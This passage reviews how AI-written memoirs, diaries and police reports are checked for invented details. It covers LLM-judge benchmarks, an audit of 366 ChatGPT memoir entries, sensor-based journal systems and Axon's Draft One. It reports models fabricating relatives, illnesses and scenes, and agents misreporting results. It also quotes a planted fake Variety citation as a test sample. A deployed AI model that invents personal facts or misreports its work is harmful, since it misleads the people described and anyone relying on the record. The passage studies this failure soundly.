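The auditors then tested the judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, by giving it a deliberately wrong but on-topic answer to every question. It accepted 62.81% of them. It caught about 89% of specific errors, such as a wrong name or date, but accepted nearly two thirds of the vague answers that missed every detail.

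A judge's sensitivity therefore depends on the kind of error. Someone who planted only wrong names would conclude that GPT-4o-mini catches about nine errors in ten. A fair test for diaries and memoirs should include the things models tend to invent, such as relatives, feelings and whole scenes, as well as vague claims like "we had been through so much together". A current model would probably do better than GPT-4o-mini, which is old and small, but developers were still submitting new LoCoMo scores in March 2026.

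### Writing the facts before the text

LoCoMo's creators generated the conversations first and extracted the answers afterwards. In *Ground Truth First*, Spencer reverses the order. A program writes a fictional user's life as a list of facts, noting when each is true and where it will appear, such as in a chat or an email from someone else. Amazon's Nova Pro then writes the chats and emails, and a checker confirms that every fact is in them. The questions and answers come from the list, so a mistake in the text can't change the answer key.

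To check that the text supported the answers, Spencer gave a model the complete text and 220 of the questions. The model got 215 right. In the other five, the only evidence was something another person had written, such as a relative's email, and the model declined to treat it as fact. Evaluators of real accounts also have to decide whether to accept a personal detail when the only evidence for it is what someone else wrote.

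The checker looks only for facts missing from the text, so it doesn't catch details that Nova Pro has added. Models tend to invent details when they write about a person from a short list of facts, as Nova Pro does here. Spencer found one such addition and leaves a systematic search for future work.

Scripted lives are also easier to check than real ones. Spencer acknowledges that the generated users are tidier than real people, whose records contain nicknames, private jokes and plans that someone cancelled in person or by phone. A scripted life consists only of its listed facts, with no person to ask about anything else, so any unlisted detail is an addition, whereas in a real life it may be true but unrecorded. A judge that does well on scripted lives may therefore do worse on a real memoir.

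### Whether models can detect invented details

Qiu and colleagues planted errors in texts to build their benchmark, HaluCheck, which has 42,980 pairs of accurate and altered texts in English and Chinese. Some are factual passages, and others are records of AI agents at work.

Three language models altered the factual passages by attaching a fact to the wrong person or thing, changing a number or date, or inventing a detail. A passage stayed in the benchmark only if all three models gave the change a high enough score. One altered passage, about the song "There! I've Said It Again", shifts several dates slightly and includes an invented citation to a 1946 issue of *Variety* that supposedly credited the song's long success to its unusual modulation.

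Qiu and colleagues don't give a separate score for invented details. In the closest test, models labeled each of 500 English encyclopedia entries about things that don't exist as false, accurate or uncertain. The last column of the table gives their scores on a different set of passages about real subjects, some altered and some accurate. On that set, "uncertain" earned half a point.

| Model | Called the invented entry false | Uncertain | Accepted it | Score on passages about real subjects |
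|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.8% | 93.2% | 0% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.0% | 92.0% | 0% | 71.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 57.8% | 42.2% | 0% | 72.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 93.4% | 6.6% | 0% | 65.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 94.8% | 2.2% | 3.0% | 53.8% |

The invented entries are all false, so they measure a judge's sensitivity but not its specificity. The small Qwen3-8B did very well on them, but on the passages about real subjects it scored little more than the 50% it could get by calling everything false. Gemini 3.1 Pro seldom called an invented entry false, but it never accepted one, and it was by far the best at separating altered passages from accurate ones.

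When the records don't cover a claim about a private person, "uncertain" is usually the right answer. A judge that can only choose between true and false will be wrong about many such claims.

The benchmark also grades its altered passages by difficulty, and the ones with invented details like the *Variety* citation belong to the "subtle" group. On average, the 14 models caught 87.5% of the obvious cases, 76.7% of the moderate ones and 81.6% of the subtle ones. The subtle passages may have been easier than the moderate ones because they contained other changes besides the invented details, which gave the models more to notice.

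Checking the records of AI agents is closer to checking a diary against the data on a phone, because the evidence is in the model's input rather than in what it learned in training. The best accuracy was 72.4% in English and 64.6% in Chinese.

Unfounded assumptions in an agent's plans were the hardest errors to catch. The models flagged 73.3% of them on average, compared with 83.9% of cases where an agent misreported a result. In one example, an agent looking for an actor's films decides to start with Australian ones because the actor is Australian. This assumption resembles MirageBench's stereotype claims. Newer models may do better, but these results are a reason to test a judge on such claims separately.

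*FaithBench* reported worse results in 2024. The best detector it tested, GPT-4-Turbo, had a balanced accuracy (the mean of sensitivity and specificity) of 58%, while guessing gives 50%. But the researchers had selected summaries on which popular detectors disagreed, so this figure does not apply to ordinary text.

FaithBench's results on human annotators are less dated. Its 11 annotators were mostly specialists in hallucination detection, but when they worked alone, their agreement was sometimes no better than chance. After they discussed their disagreements, agreement reached 0.75 for clear cases, on a scale similar to kappa, but only 0.58 when questionable cases counted as a separate category. One person's labels are therefore a weak standard for borderline claims.

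### Fluent text, related models and leaked facts

LLM judges tend to be lenient towards text that looks good. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased* (2026) reviews earlier work and reports that judges favour longer answers more than people do, and that fake references and rich formatting sway them. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested judges for 12 kinds of bias and found that even strong ones were prone to several.

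Better judges are less biased, but they still show bias. Yang and colleagues scored how much harmless padding swayed each judge's verdicts. Their weakest judge scored 0.55, while models by the Chinese company MiniMax scored about 0.13. The MiniMax models also changed 12% to 15% of their verdicts when the two answers swapped places.

Most of this evidence comes from judges that choose between whole answers. A judge that checks one short claim against the records has less prose to sway it, which is another reason to split an account into claims. But splitting won't remove an invented source. A model that writes "I told Ana that same night how much I had cried" has invented a witness, and a careless judge might accept the crying because Ana supposedly heard about it.

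Judges also tend to favour their own outputs, and perhaps those of related models. In Spencer's study, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote all the answers, and Claude Sonnet 5 graded them much more leniently than DeepSeek did. This could be favouritism, but DeepSeek may be stricter with all models. To find out, Spencer would need both judges to grade answers from both families.

A judge can also make mistakes because it has information the writer didn't have. If it has read that Marta is the narrator's sister, it may accept "my sister" as grounded even though the writer had no evidence for it. The MirageBench judge saw each user's full profile. It was instructed to use the profile only to find contradictions, but Sun and colleagues can't fully rule out that the profile influenced borderline labels. Ratings can also be unreliable when the judge knows where a text came from. Renze discarded one set of ratings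 because the rater had generated the entries and knew which model had written each one.

It is safest to use two separate judges. One sees only the supplied evidence and decides whether the writer had a basis for each claim, and the other sees the verification record and decides whether the claim is true. Evaluators who have already used a single judge can estimate how often the verification record influenced its labels by having it label a few hundred claims again without that record. If the label for "my sister" changes from grounded to invented, the first label relied on information the writer never saw.

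## An audit of 366 AI-written memoir entries

In the summer of 2025, Heather Wilde Renze, a technology executive and early employee of the note-taking company Evernote, used ChatGPT to draft a gift book about her life. The book had 366 first-person entries, one for each day of a leap year, totaling about 199,000 words. Each entry drew a lesson from a short anecdote. A year later, before assembling the finished edition, she had AI agents check every anecdote against her records. She published the results in August 2026. She knows of no earlier audit of this kind on an AI-written autobiography, though her literature search was informal.

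### What the models had and what the checkers had

OpenAI's o3-pro designed a template for the book, and GPT-4o, o3 and o4-mini-high wrote entries in ChatGPT conversations. An unidentified model in the code editor Cursor also ran a version of the same prompt. According to the surviving logs, the models had a template, two example entries containing some personal facts, and a quotation for each day. From these they had to write about 540 words a day, including a memory. The logs don't show them receiving Renze's memoirs or other writing.

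Besides the two memoirs and the large collection of articles and talks, the checkers had a ledger of her anecdotes, a list of her speaking engagements, a music catalogue with notes on the periods of her life, and the web. Renze excluded the book and the ChatGPT logs because they were not independent sources.

The checkers were agents based on Anthropic's Claude. They picked out the central scene of each entry, searched the records, and gave the scene one of four verdicts with a note on the evidence.

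| Verdict | Meaning | Entries | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | The records back the specific scene | 12 | 3.3% |
| Weak | A real person or setting, but an unsupported scene | 227 | 62.0% |
| Unverified | Nothing in the records connects to the scene | 108 | 29.5% |
| Contradicted | The entry states something false about her life | 19 | 5.2% |

"Weak" and "unverified" are both forms of "absent". Renze's main figure counts every entry not rated "verified" as having failed the check, which gives 354 of 366 entries, or 96.7%. She calls this a verification-failure rate, not a fabrication rate.

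She gives the 96.7% a 95% confidence interval of 94.4% to 98.1%, using a formula known as the Wilson interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share (0.967), n is the number of entries (366), and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The simpler textbook formula, p ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n), works badly when a share is close to 0 or 1. If 60 out of 60 entries fail, it gives an interval from 100% to 100%, as if there were no uncertainty, while Wilson's formula gives 94% to 100%.

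The interval means less than usual because the agents checked every entry in the book, and there is no larger set to estimate. It can only describe what the same models would have written if Renze had run them again, and it assumes that entries fail independently. It also does not account for mistakes by the checkers.

### Real settings, false memories

The contradicted entries are the easiest to learn from, because the truth is known. Several of them start from something real.

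| In Renze's life | In the entries |
|---|---|
| She lived in an RV at Disney World | She took an RV trip to Disney with "the kids", who don't exist |
| She lived on a sailboat in Mexico | She sailed across oceans and prepared to sail to New Zealand |
| She survived a car accident as a teenager | A car hit her as an adult, and she lay in hospital unsure if she would walk again |
| She co-founded the conference AntarctiConf | She was too scared to apply to AntarctiConf, then applied and got in |

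The first three facts on the left come from entries that the audit verified, and the fourth is on her GitHub profile. All four false versions are clear examples of grounded drift, even though the audit classed them as "contradicted" rather than "weak". Other entries gave her a false medical history, or said she had feared a diagnosis before she received it, when she had not.

Renze lists nine recurring false premises and searched the checkers' notes for keywords related to each. The searches flagged 31 days, with up to five days per premise. Renze confirmed that one premise, about education, was true, although the checkers had marked it as wrong.

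The counts are rough in other ways too. The list of flagged days includes two entries that the audit verified, one of them about the real teenage accident. It also omits five contradicted entries that one of the paper's lists assigns to a false premise, including the entry for 11 December, even though that entry describes her sailing across oceans.

Models repeatedly gave the same person the same imaginary children. Renze describes the false premises as behaving like "attractors", which a model drifts towards each time it writes. A simpler explanation is that the models may have copied the children from earlier entries, since they wrote many of the entries within long ChatGPT conversations. The entries for 8 and 29 August both refer to an RV trip with the kids, which looks more like copying than two separate inventions. The models could also have misread something in the two example entries.

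Renze had the data to distinguish these explanations. She later generated new entries one at a time, so that no entry could influence another. If the children appeared in those entries too, copying couldn't be the reason, but the paper doesn't report whether they did.

### The twelve that survived

Most of the verified scenes come from Renze's public career or from stories she has told for years. For example, she joined Evernote as employee number eight, and nobody celebrated when the company reached 100 million users. In a college interview at Kodak, the interviewer asked her how many gas stations there were in the United States, then admitted not knowing the answer.

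A model could not have guessed the Kodak story, so it must have come from the example entries, from Renze's published writing in the training data, or from something she typed into the chat. Her career is easy to look up. Sessionize's speaker page *Heather Wilde Renze* describes her as a founding team member of Evernote and a regular contributor to Inc.com. One of the logged ChatGPT conversations is titled "Bio-based Anecdote Generation", which suggests that at least some of the entries drew on a biography. Renze acknowledges that any such extra material is undocumented.

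We don't know exactly how little biographical material the models had. If they did have a biography, some of the weak entries are worse failures than they seem, because the models embroidered real material. If they didn't, nearly every entry had to fail, because a model that must write a memory with none to work from will invent one, and the invention will almost never match a real event. A human ghostwriter with the same instructions would have done about as badly. The 96.7% therefore mostly measures what happens when people ask for memories without supplying any, and we can learn little from it about how faithfully these models treat evidence they do have.

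### What the raters agreed on

Because a model had assigned the verdicts, Renze had two models from a different family re-rate random samples of 60 entries each. Rater B had already seen the audit's totals and a few of its rulings, while Rater C had seen nothing from the audit.

B agreed with the original audit on whether an entry passed in 57 of 60 cases, and C agreed in 59 of 60. This is good evidence that almost all the entries failed, but the samples contained very few passes. In B's sample, the original audit passed three entries and B passed two, with only one in common. C passed none, including the one entry in its sample that the original audit had passed. The list of twelve entries that passed the original audit is therefore much less certain than the failure rate.

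The raters agreed far less on all four verdicts, with a kappa of 0.387 for B and 0.573 for C. A fourth model, rater E, later rated 60 of the original entries for a different part of the study.

| Rater | Entries | Verified | Weak | Unverified | Contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original audit | 366 | 12 | 227 | 108 | 19 |
| Rater B | 60 | 2 | 26 | 26 | 6 |
| Rater C | 60 | 0 | 49 | 10 | 1 |
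| Rater E | 60 | 1 | 16 | 43 | 0 |

Most of the disagreement was over the line between "weak" and "unverified". The entry for 22 January contains the sentence "At Evernote, I was working 80-hour weeks." The records clearly show that Renze worked at Evernote, but they don't mention 80-hour weeks. The closest match in her memoir is "four hundred and eighty hours", which is about something else. The original audit rated the entry "unverified" because nothing supported the 80-hour weeks. Raters B and C rated it "weak" because Evernote was a real setting.

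Both readings fit the rubric, which doesn't define a setting. Renze proposes that future audits count an entry as weak only if a specific person, event or other datable thing from the records appears inside the scene. A real employer or city in the background isn't enough. Under this rule, the 80-hour weeks would be unverified. She came up with the rule after seeing the disagreements and, rightly, didn't apply it to her own results, so it's unclear how many of the 227 weak entries would still be weak.

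Claims of this type are a poor fit for the rubric. Working 80-hour weeks is a habit rather than a scene, and the claim may well be true, since plenty of people at growing startups do it.

Renze treats the count of contradicted entries as more reliable, and lists the 5.2% rate among the results that hold up under re-rating. Rater B's table doesn't support this. Of B's 60 entries, the original audit had marked two as contradicted and B marked six, but they agreed on only one. The original audit had rated four of B's six as weak. A checker who searches harder or reads the records more strictly may find more falsehoods, so the count of 19 could easily be too low.

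It could also be too low because the verdict applied only to the central scene, so a false claim in the background didn't necessarily count. For example, the searches for recurring premises flagged five days for inflating Renze's role at Evernote, but the audit rated none of those days as contradicted.

### How common is grounded drift?

Renze's main conclusion about the failures is that grounded drift is the most common type. She writes that "weak" was the single largest category in all three independent ratings of the entries, but in rater B's it tied with "unverified" at 26. Rater E, whose ratings she doesn't include in the three, rated 43 entries "unverified" and only 16 "weak".

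Renze's paper states that the grounded-drift account would fail if unverified entries outnumbered weak ones among the failures. By that standard, the account passes in the original audit and in C's ratings but fails in E's. In B's ratings, the numbers of unverified and weak entries are equal.

E's ratings shouldn't decide the matter alone. E saw only a few short excerpts from the records for each entry, picked by a keyword search, so it could easily have missed that a person or place was real. The weak share in the samples ranges from 27% to 82% with E's ratings and from 43% to 82% without them, so the estimate is imprecise either way.

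The paper's examples are better evidence for grounded drift than these percentages, which vary with the evaluator. The RV, the sailboat and the accident show that drift happens, that it can be specific, and that someone who knew Renze slightly might believe the result.

### Newer models, same instructions

In August 2026, Renze tested whether the audit's results were due to the age of its models. Two newer models, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, wrote entries for the same 60 days, given only the documented inputs from 2025. For a third set, GPT-5.4 also received excerpts from Renze's records and instructions to use only supported material, invent no people or events, and admit when it didn't know something. Rater D rated all three sets without knowing which model had written what, while rater E rated the 2025 originals.

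| Entries | Verified | Weak | Unverified | Contradicted | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 originals | 1 | 16 | 43 | 0 | 98.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 | 1 | 59 | 0 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 | 14 | 46 | 0 | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 with excerpts | 10 | 26 | 24 | 0 | 83.3% |

Renze correctly concludes that the problem hasn't gone away and isn't limited to one company, but this test could hardly have shown anything else. Neither model has access to Renze's private life, and a more capable model still can't know what happened to a stranger. It would be better for a model to write the lesson without a made-up memory, or to ask for a real one. Raters had to count that as a failure too, because their instructions were to mark an entry "unverified" if it asserted nothing checkable. A model that invented nothing would therefore have scored 100%, the same as one that invented everything.

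We therefore can't tell from the table how much GPT-5.4 invented. Its 59 unverified entries may contain many invented events, such as hospital visits, or some may be bland reflections that make no factual claims. Renze has not published the entries.

Monperrus, by contrast, asked for a third-person biography of himself. GPT-4o, one of the models behind Renze's book, made two errors, and o4-mini made seven. GPT-5 and several smaller models, including GPT-4o-mini and o3-mini, made none. GPT-5 also told the reader to check elsewhere for the most accurate information. A more careful model can do better on a biography by sticking to public facts and leaving out the rest, but it can't do that when writing a daily anecdote about someone's life.

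### Writing with the records

The set with excerpts is the most informative part of the study because it is the only one where we know the model had evidence. The excerpts did help. Ten of the 60 scenes in this set were verified, compared with none when GPT-5.4 had no excerpts, and a difference that large would occur by chance only about once in 800 tries.

Most of the entries still failed, and the paper's results seem to show the model departing from the evidence it was given. With excerpts, the number of weak entries from GPT-5.4 rose from 1 to 26. The same rater judged both sets, so a change of rater can't explain the increase. The model put the real people and places it was given into its stories, but in 26 cases the rater found no support for the story itself. This could be worse for readers than before, because a vague anecdote about a difficult boss is easier to discount than one that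 names a real colleague and so sounds like a memory.

But the 83.3% probably overstates how much was invented, for three reasons. First, the program chose excerpts by taking the first six keywords from the day's quotation and finding the passages in Renze's records that contained the most of them. For a quotation about patience or courage, the best matches might be passages that happen to use those words but contain no usable story. A person helping Renze with the book would have looked for an anecdote that suited the lesson.

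The rater may not have seen the same excerpts as the writer, because Renze ran the search again on the text of each finished entry. If the second search returned different passages, a scene that GPT-5.4 had copied faithfully from her memoir could look unsupported.

GPT-5.4 had instructions to acknowledge when it lacked information. If it sometimes followed them by leaving out the anecdote, those entries are among the 24 unverified ones and count as failures. Kalai and colleagues criticize ordinary benchmarks for also counting abstentions as failures.

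A system built for the purpose can do much better, at least on an easier test. *StorySage* (Talaei, Hippler and colleagues, 2025) describes software that interviews people over several sessions and writes their autobiography as it goes. For each passage, the writing model receives the memories to include and what the user originally said about them, and it must link its sentences to those memories.

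In a simulation, GPT-4o mini played four real people using their Wikipedia biographies, and each simulated person completed ten interviews of 20 questions. With GPT-4o as the main model, an LLM judge found that the simulated users' statements supported 99.3% of the claims in StorySage's autobiographies, compared with 98.6% for a simpler version of the system. Across three models, the two systems scored between 96.4% and 99.9%.

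These are percentages of claims, while Renze's are percentages of scenes, which exaggerates the gap but doesn't fully explain it. If each scene had ten claims and each claim independently had a 99.3% chance of being supported, about 93% of scenes would be fully supported, against 17% in Renze's test. Most of the difference probably comes from the material. StorySage prompts the user for a story and then writes it, while GPT-5.4 had to find one in a handful of passages chosen by keyword.

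Real users may also fare worse than simulated ones. When 20 adults tried an early prototype of StorySage, they noticed hallucinations in their autobiographies.

### Keeping the lesson and dropping the scene

Renze's own remedy for the book is simpler than better retrieval. If an entry has no verified story, she rewrites it to keep the lesson and drop the scene. The entry for 3 December has her preparing to sail to New Zealand while everyone gives her advice. A version without the voyage might read:

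> Everyone has advice for you when you are about to do something hard. Listen to it, then decide for yourself.

This makes no claim about her past, so it can't be false the way the voyage was, but it is duller and could appear in anybody's book. To limit the loss, Renze planned first to search her writing for more true anecdotes that could replace some of the invented ones. The December entry, for example, could use her real time on the sailboat in Mexico.

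The rewriting has to remove false claims about the narrator's life as well as invented scenes. "After years at sea, I have learned to decide for myself" has no scene, but it keeps the false sailing career. Renze hasn't measured how well the rewriting works or what readers think of it.

### One life, checked mostly by models

The audit covers only one person, who is unusual in having two memoirs and a long list of published talks. For someone less public, the models would have fewer real employers and events to build on, so there might be less grounded drift and more generic invention. The checkers would also have less published material to check against, so they could contradict fewer scenes.

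Even Renze's records are biased toward stories she chose to tell. Her memoirs and the ledger of anecdotes account for nearly nine in ten of the sources that the checkers cited, and an ordinary true afternoon at Evernote wouldn't be in them. To measure how often true stories fail the same check, Renze could write 60 new anecdotes from memory, mix them with the models' entries, and have the same raters judge them all. If half of hers failed, the 96.7% would be weaker evidence of invention. Maynez and colleagues found a similar result in news summaries, where journalists added unsupported material about as often as the software did.

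Renze could also settle many of the 335 weak and unverified entries by saying whether the scene happened. She ruled on only four points and leaves a blind check by a human for future work. Her memory of small details, though, may be less reliable after a year with the drafts. In an experiment in Kohno's *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation* (2026), people who had watched a video of a car accident remembered it less accurately after reading a misleading AI summary.

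Every rater in the study was a language model, so their agreement could reflect shared mistakes. Renze acknowledges this. She also discloses that she discarded one rater's ratings because that rater had written the entries, which was the right decision. That rater gave the same verdict as the blind one on 74.4% of 180 entries, with a kappa of 0.383. Rater B agreed with the original audit almost exactly as well, so knowing the answers may not have distorted the discarded ratings much. The rubric may just be hard to apply consistently.

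A language model also drafted the paper, and a second one checked it. An earlier version wrongly stated that humans alone had assigned the audit's verdicts. An outside reviewer caught the mistake, and Renze reports it in the final version.

No other group seems to have repeated the audit. Anyone can recompute the main percentages, because Renze has published the date and verdict for every entry. She has withheld the text of the entries because publishing it would spread hundreds of unsupported stories about her under her own name. She offers the text to researchers on request.

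## Diaries from sensors and police reports from body cameras

Renze's checkers worked mostly from stories she had chosen to tell, so they could neither confirm nor rule out most of the memoir's scenes. Phones and police body cameras record events as they happen, though incompletely. Location data might show that a phone's owner took the ferry on 14 June, but not that Marta is the owner's sister. An evaluator can still be stricter about anything the device should have captured. If a journal puts someone in a shop for half an hour while their phone was across town, the claim is probably false, not just unproven.

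A model working from recordings can also report background signals as things the person did. For example, a phone detects the Wi-Fi of shops that its owner only walks past, and a body camera's microphone picks up a television in the background.

### Journals from phone data

*AutoLife* (Xu, Tong and colleagues, 2024) is an early system that writes a journal from a phone's sensors, without photos, sound or typing. An app records movement, air pressure, location and the names of nearby Wi-Fi networks for 15 seconds of every minute. Simple rules turn these readings into motion labels, such as "walking" for at least 50 steps a minute at under 1.8 metres per second. GPT-4o describes a map of the area, and GPT-3.5 guesses the surroundings from the network names. GPT-4o mini then merges the descriptions, picks the motion that best fits the place, and writes the journal.

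AutoLife is designed to guess what the user is doing. Its prompt includes an instruction to infer activities such as dining, and a sample entry in which a person at a library is "likely reading and researching". AutoLife correctly inferred from a network called "CPS-IoT WEEK 2024" that the user was at a technology event. In one journal, it also suggested that the user may have been swimming, which Xu and colleagues call a reasonable speculation.

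Yun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AirLog*, built a system for shopping malls, where GPS is unreliable. AirLog works in three stages:

1. It turns a photo of the mall's directory into a map. An image model redraws the floor plan as plain shapes, ordinary software traces their outlines, and GPT-4o reads the shop name inside each one.
2. It reconstructs the route. A language model reads the Wi-Fi names and lists the shops that may be nearby, each with a confidence score, while the motion sensors supply steps and turns.
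3. It groups the route into visits with durations, labels what the person was probably doing, and has a model write the journal from those visits.

In the second stage, the program considers only routes that someone could walk on the map, and picks the one with the highest total of

score of one step = β × Wi-Fi match + α × direction match + γ × distance match + bonus

The Wi-Fi match falls as the route moves away from the shops whose networks the phone detected. The direction and distance matches compare the route with the phone's motion data. If the phone detects KFC's network while its owner walks steadily down the corridor, a route that stops inside KFC fits the motion data badly. The bonus rewards agreement with a direction implied by two confident Wi-Fi readings in a row. The Greek letters are weights. Before the journal is due, a filter also discards networks that the phone detected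 only occasionally over a long part of the visit, because they were probably in the background.

### A hallucination rate of zero

Eleven volunteers carried phones on ordinary shopping trips and wrote a short reference journal after each. Yun and colleagues compared AirLog with a version of AutoLife adapted for malls and with SenLLM, which has a language model work out the visits directly from the sensor data.

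| System | Hallucination rate | BERTScore F1 |
|---|---|---|
| SenLLM | 0.667 | 0.330 |
| AutoLife | 0.636 | 0.409 |
| AirLog | 0.000 | 0.506 |

The hallucination rate is the share of journals that contain a hallucination. In one case, a volunteer spent about half an hour in Uniqlo. AutoLife's journal added The North Face, and SenLLM's journal placed the volunteer near Nike and Levi's. AirLog's journal named only Uniqlo.

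The improvement is large, but AirLog's journals may still contain invented details even with a hallucination rate of zero. Yun and colleagues count content as a hallucination if it is "not supported by evidence and is factually inconsistent with the target context". Read literally, this covers only contradicted claims, so a detail that the evidence neither supports nor contradicts wouldn't count. For example, AirLog described the Uniqlo visit as "focused" and "purposeful", which Wi-Fi scans can't show.

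In another example, the volunteer wrote of an evening trip that included "entering Five Guys to look for a meal". AirLog's journal placed the trip in the afternoon and described the user enjoying a leisurely meal there. The time is wrong, and the volunteer's account doesn't establish that anyone ate. If this journal was among those scored, the definition or the scoring was too lenient.

The sample is also small. AutoLife's 0.636 matches 7 journals out of 11, but SenLLM's 0.667 can't be a share of 11, so the number of journals may have differed between systems. If AirLog's score is 0 out of 11, its true rate could be as high as about 26% by Wilson's formula. The result also depends on the model. With Qwen3 32B instead of GPT-4o, AirLog found more of the shops people had visited (91.7%, up from 84.6%), but its hallucination rate rose to 0.313.

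The AutoLife paper reports a hallucination rate of 0.000 for AutoLife with all five language models tested, and a highest rate of 0.052 for SenLLM. These figures can't be compared with AirLog's because Xu and colleagues define hallucination as a failure to follow the required response format, which prevents software from extracting the journal. Their measure doesn't count invented events in a correctly formatted journal.

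Both systems write in the third person about "the user", which lets them hedge. AirLog's journals often use "likely". A diary app would have to turn "the user likely enjoyed a meal" into something a diarist would write, but "I enjoyed a meal" states the guess as fact. Neither paper tests this conversion.

### What similarity scores reward

Both papers also use BERTScore, which measures how similar a generated text is to a reference. A language model represents each word, or piece of a word, as a list of numbers that reflects its meaning in context. BERTScore matches every word in the generated text with the most similar word in the reference and averages the similarities to get precision. It does the same in the other direction to get recall, and F1 combines the two:

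F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Nothing in this calculation asks whether an event took place. Take the volunteer's reference for the Uniqlo trip, "In the evening, the user shopped at Uniqlo for about thirty minutes." Here are two possible journals, scored more crudely by counting the words they share with it:

| Journal | Shared words | F1 | True? |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the evening, the user shopped at Nike for about thirty minutes. | 11 of 12 | 0.92 | No |
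| The user browsed in Uniqlo for half an hour that evening. | 6 of 11 | 0.52 | Yes |

BERTScore would do better, because it counts "half an hour" as a match for "thirty minutes". But it would also give partial credit for "Nike" in place of "Uniqlo", since both are shops. In a longer journal, one false event would affect the score even less.

The scores also penalize true additions. Xu and colleagues noticed that AutoLife's journals contained valid details missing from the short references, such as taking part in conference sessions, as well as speculations such as swimming. Both lower the precision, and the score doesn't show which kind caused the drop. A system could therefore raise its BERTScore by copying the style and length of the references without becoming more accurate.

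### From body-camera audio to an officer's report

An invented threat in a police report could help convict someone, whereas an invented shop in a diary does little harm. The ACLU (2024), an American civil-liberties group, points out that police reports are often the only official account of an incident. The best-known program for drafting them is Draft One, made by the body-camera company Axon. *Cops are using AI to write reports* (Murphy and O'Brien, 2024) describes its early use in Oklahoma City, where a sergeant's camera had recorded "every word and bark" of an incident.

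Draft One transcribes the audio from the camera, and a language model turns the transcript into a narrative in the officer's voice. The model doesn't use the video, so if a suspect silently raises a fist, it has no evidence of this unless somebody mentions it. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) therefore advises officers to describe aloud what they see and to repeat what people tell them. This gives the model more material, but it makes the transcript a less independent check on the officer. If an officer calls out "he's reaching for something", the transcript will support that claim whether or not it was true.

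When the transcript lacks something the report needs, such as a suspect's appearance, the model is supposed to leave a placeholder that begins with INSERT. The wedding-vow prompt ruled out this option. Officers can't submit the report until they have dealt with every placeholder, though the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, notes that they can simply delete them. The placeholders also depend on the model detecting that information is missing. If it writes "he made a threatening gesture" instead of leaving a gap, no placeholder prompts the officer to correct it.

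Before submitting the report, the officer types their name under a statement that they have reviewed it and believe it to be "an accurate representation of my recollection". The statement doesn't require them to have watched the footage again, and police departments can change its wording. Officers can copy up to half of a draft, 250 characters at a time, before they have to sign.

Departments can also turn on two stricter checks. One requires officers to change a minimum amount of text, and the other plants obvious errors that they must find and remove. The sheriff's office in Summit County, Utah, used planted errors in a trial and considered them essential, according to The Park Record's *Heber City Police Department test-pilots AI software* (2025). The office then decided not to buy Draft One, partly because reading the drafts that carefully took up much of the time the software saved.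 In nearby Heber City, where the planted-error setting was off, the police chief had not heard of it. Removing the planted errors shows that an officer has read the draft, but the officer could still miss a plausible false statement.

Officers can add typed or spoken notes before the model writes the report, or generate a report from notes alone. Axon doesn't store these notes, and its logs show only that the officer supplied some. So when a claim has no basis in the recording, an evaluator can't always tell whether the model invented it or took it from the officer's notes.

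### Studies of quality and speed

Axon's engineers have published one evaluation, in *Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs* (Kulkarni, Yang and colleagues, 2025). In this double-blind study, 24 experts with backgrounds in equity and inclusion in law enforcement compared 113 pairs of reports. Each pair had one report written with the system and one written without it.

| Average score | Without the system | With the system |
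|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 3.73 | 3.83 |
| Neutrality | 4.12 | 4.13 |
| Objectivity | 4.11 | 4.12 |
| Terminology | 3.97 | 4.20 |
| Coherence | 3.75 | 4.05 |
| Overall | 3.93 | 4.06 |

Only the differences in terminology (p = 0.033) and coherence (p = 0.019) were statistically significant. Neither would remain significant under a common correction for multiple tests, which requires p to be below 0.01 when five qualities are compared.

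None of the scores measures whether the reports were true, and the paper describes no comparison with the footage. A report with an invented detail could score well on every quality in the table, and the detail might even make it look more complete. The study supports the claim that officers using the system write reports that read at least as well as their usual ones.

The evidence on whether AI drafting saves officers time is mixed. Officers told Axon that the system saved them 21.93 minutes per report, or 41.81% of the usual time. In May 2026, Heber City's police chief, Parker Sever, said that a report that used to take an hour now took about 10 minutes, according to KPCW's *Heber City police using AI for live translation, report writing* (2026). But *From Weapons to Events* (Mustafa and Husain, 2026) cites a randomized trial by Ian Adams and colleagues of a tool that drafts reports from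 body-camera audio, which found no change in completion time. A randomized trial is better evidence than officers' own estimates, though the effect may vary between departments and versions of the software.

Even a reliable time saving would be hard to interpret without a measure of accuracy, because an officer can finish a report fastest by signing the draft without reading it. David Ferguson, who heads Utah's association of criminal defense lawyers, told The Park Record that he worried more about officers who cut an hour's work to 30 seconds than about those who cut it to 10 minutes.

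### The officer who turned into a frog

The best-known error in an AI-written police report comes from Utah. In December 2025, a Heber City sergeant told FOX 13 News that the department's software had described an officer turning into a frog. According to *How Utah police departments are using AI to keep streets safer*, the Disney film *The Princess and the Frog* had been playing in the background, and the software had added it to the report. The department was testing both Draft One and a rival, Code Four, which uses video as well as audio, and FOX 13 News doesn't say which of them made the error.

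Accounts differ on where the frog error happened. MotorBiscuit, a car website, says the frog appeared in the report on a traffic stop that police staged for the reporters. This seems to be a misreading, because FOX 13 News describes the staged stop as a later demonstration that produced a fairly normal report. Axios' *How AI turned a Utah police officer into a frog* (2026) also cites police as saying the film was playing at a scene.

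But The Park Record has an earlier version. Sever told the story to the city council in late October, before Heber City's own trial began, and attributed it to his son-in-law's department in West Jordan. A Harry Potter film was on, and the report also included a magic book that granted wishes. West Jordan was trying AI report writing at the time, as KSL's *AI revolution* confirms. There may have been two similar errors, but it seems more likely that people retelling a single story changed its setting from West Jordan to Heber City. None of these accounts reproduces the report.

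In every version, the software treated a film as part of the incident. The frog had a source, unlike Marta's invented sister. The transcript presumably contained the film's dialogue, so a checker that compared the report only with the transcript might have marked the claim as supported. The memory systems that stored a chatbot's "your sister" as a fact about the user made a similar mistake about who had said what.

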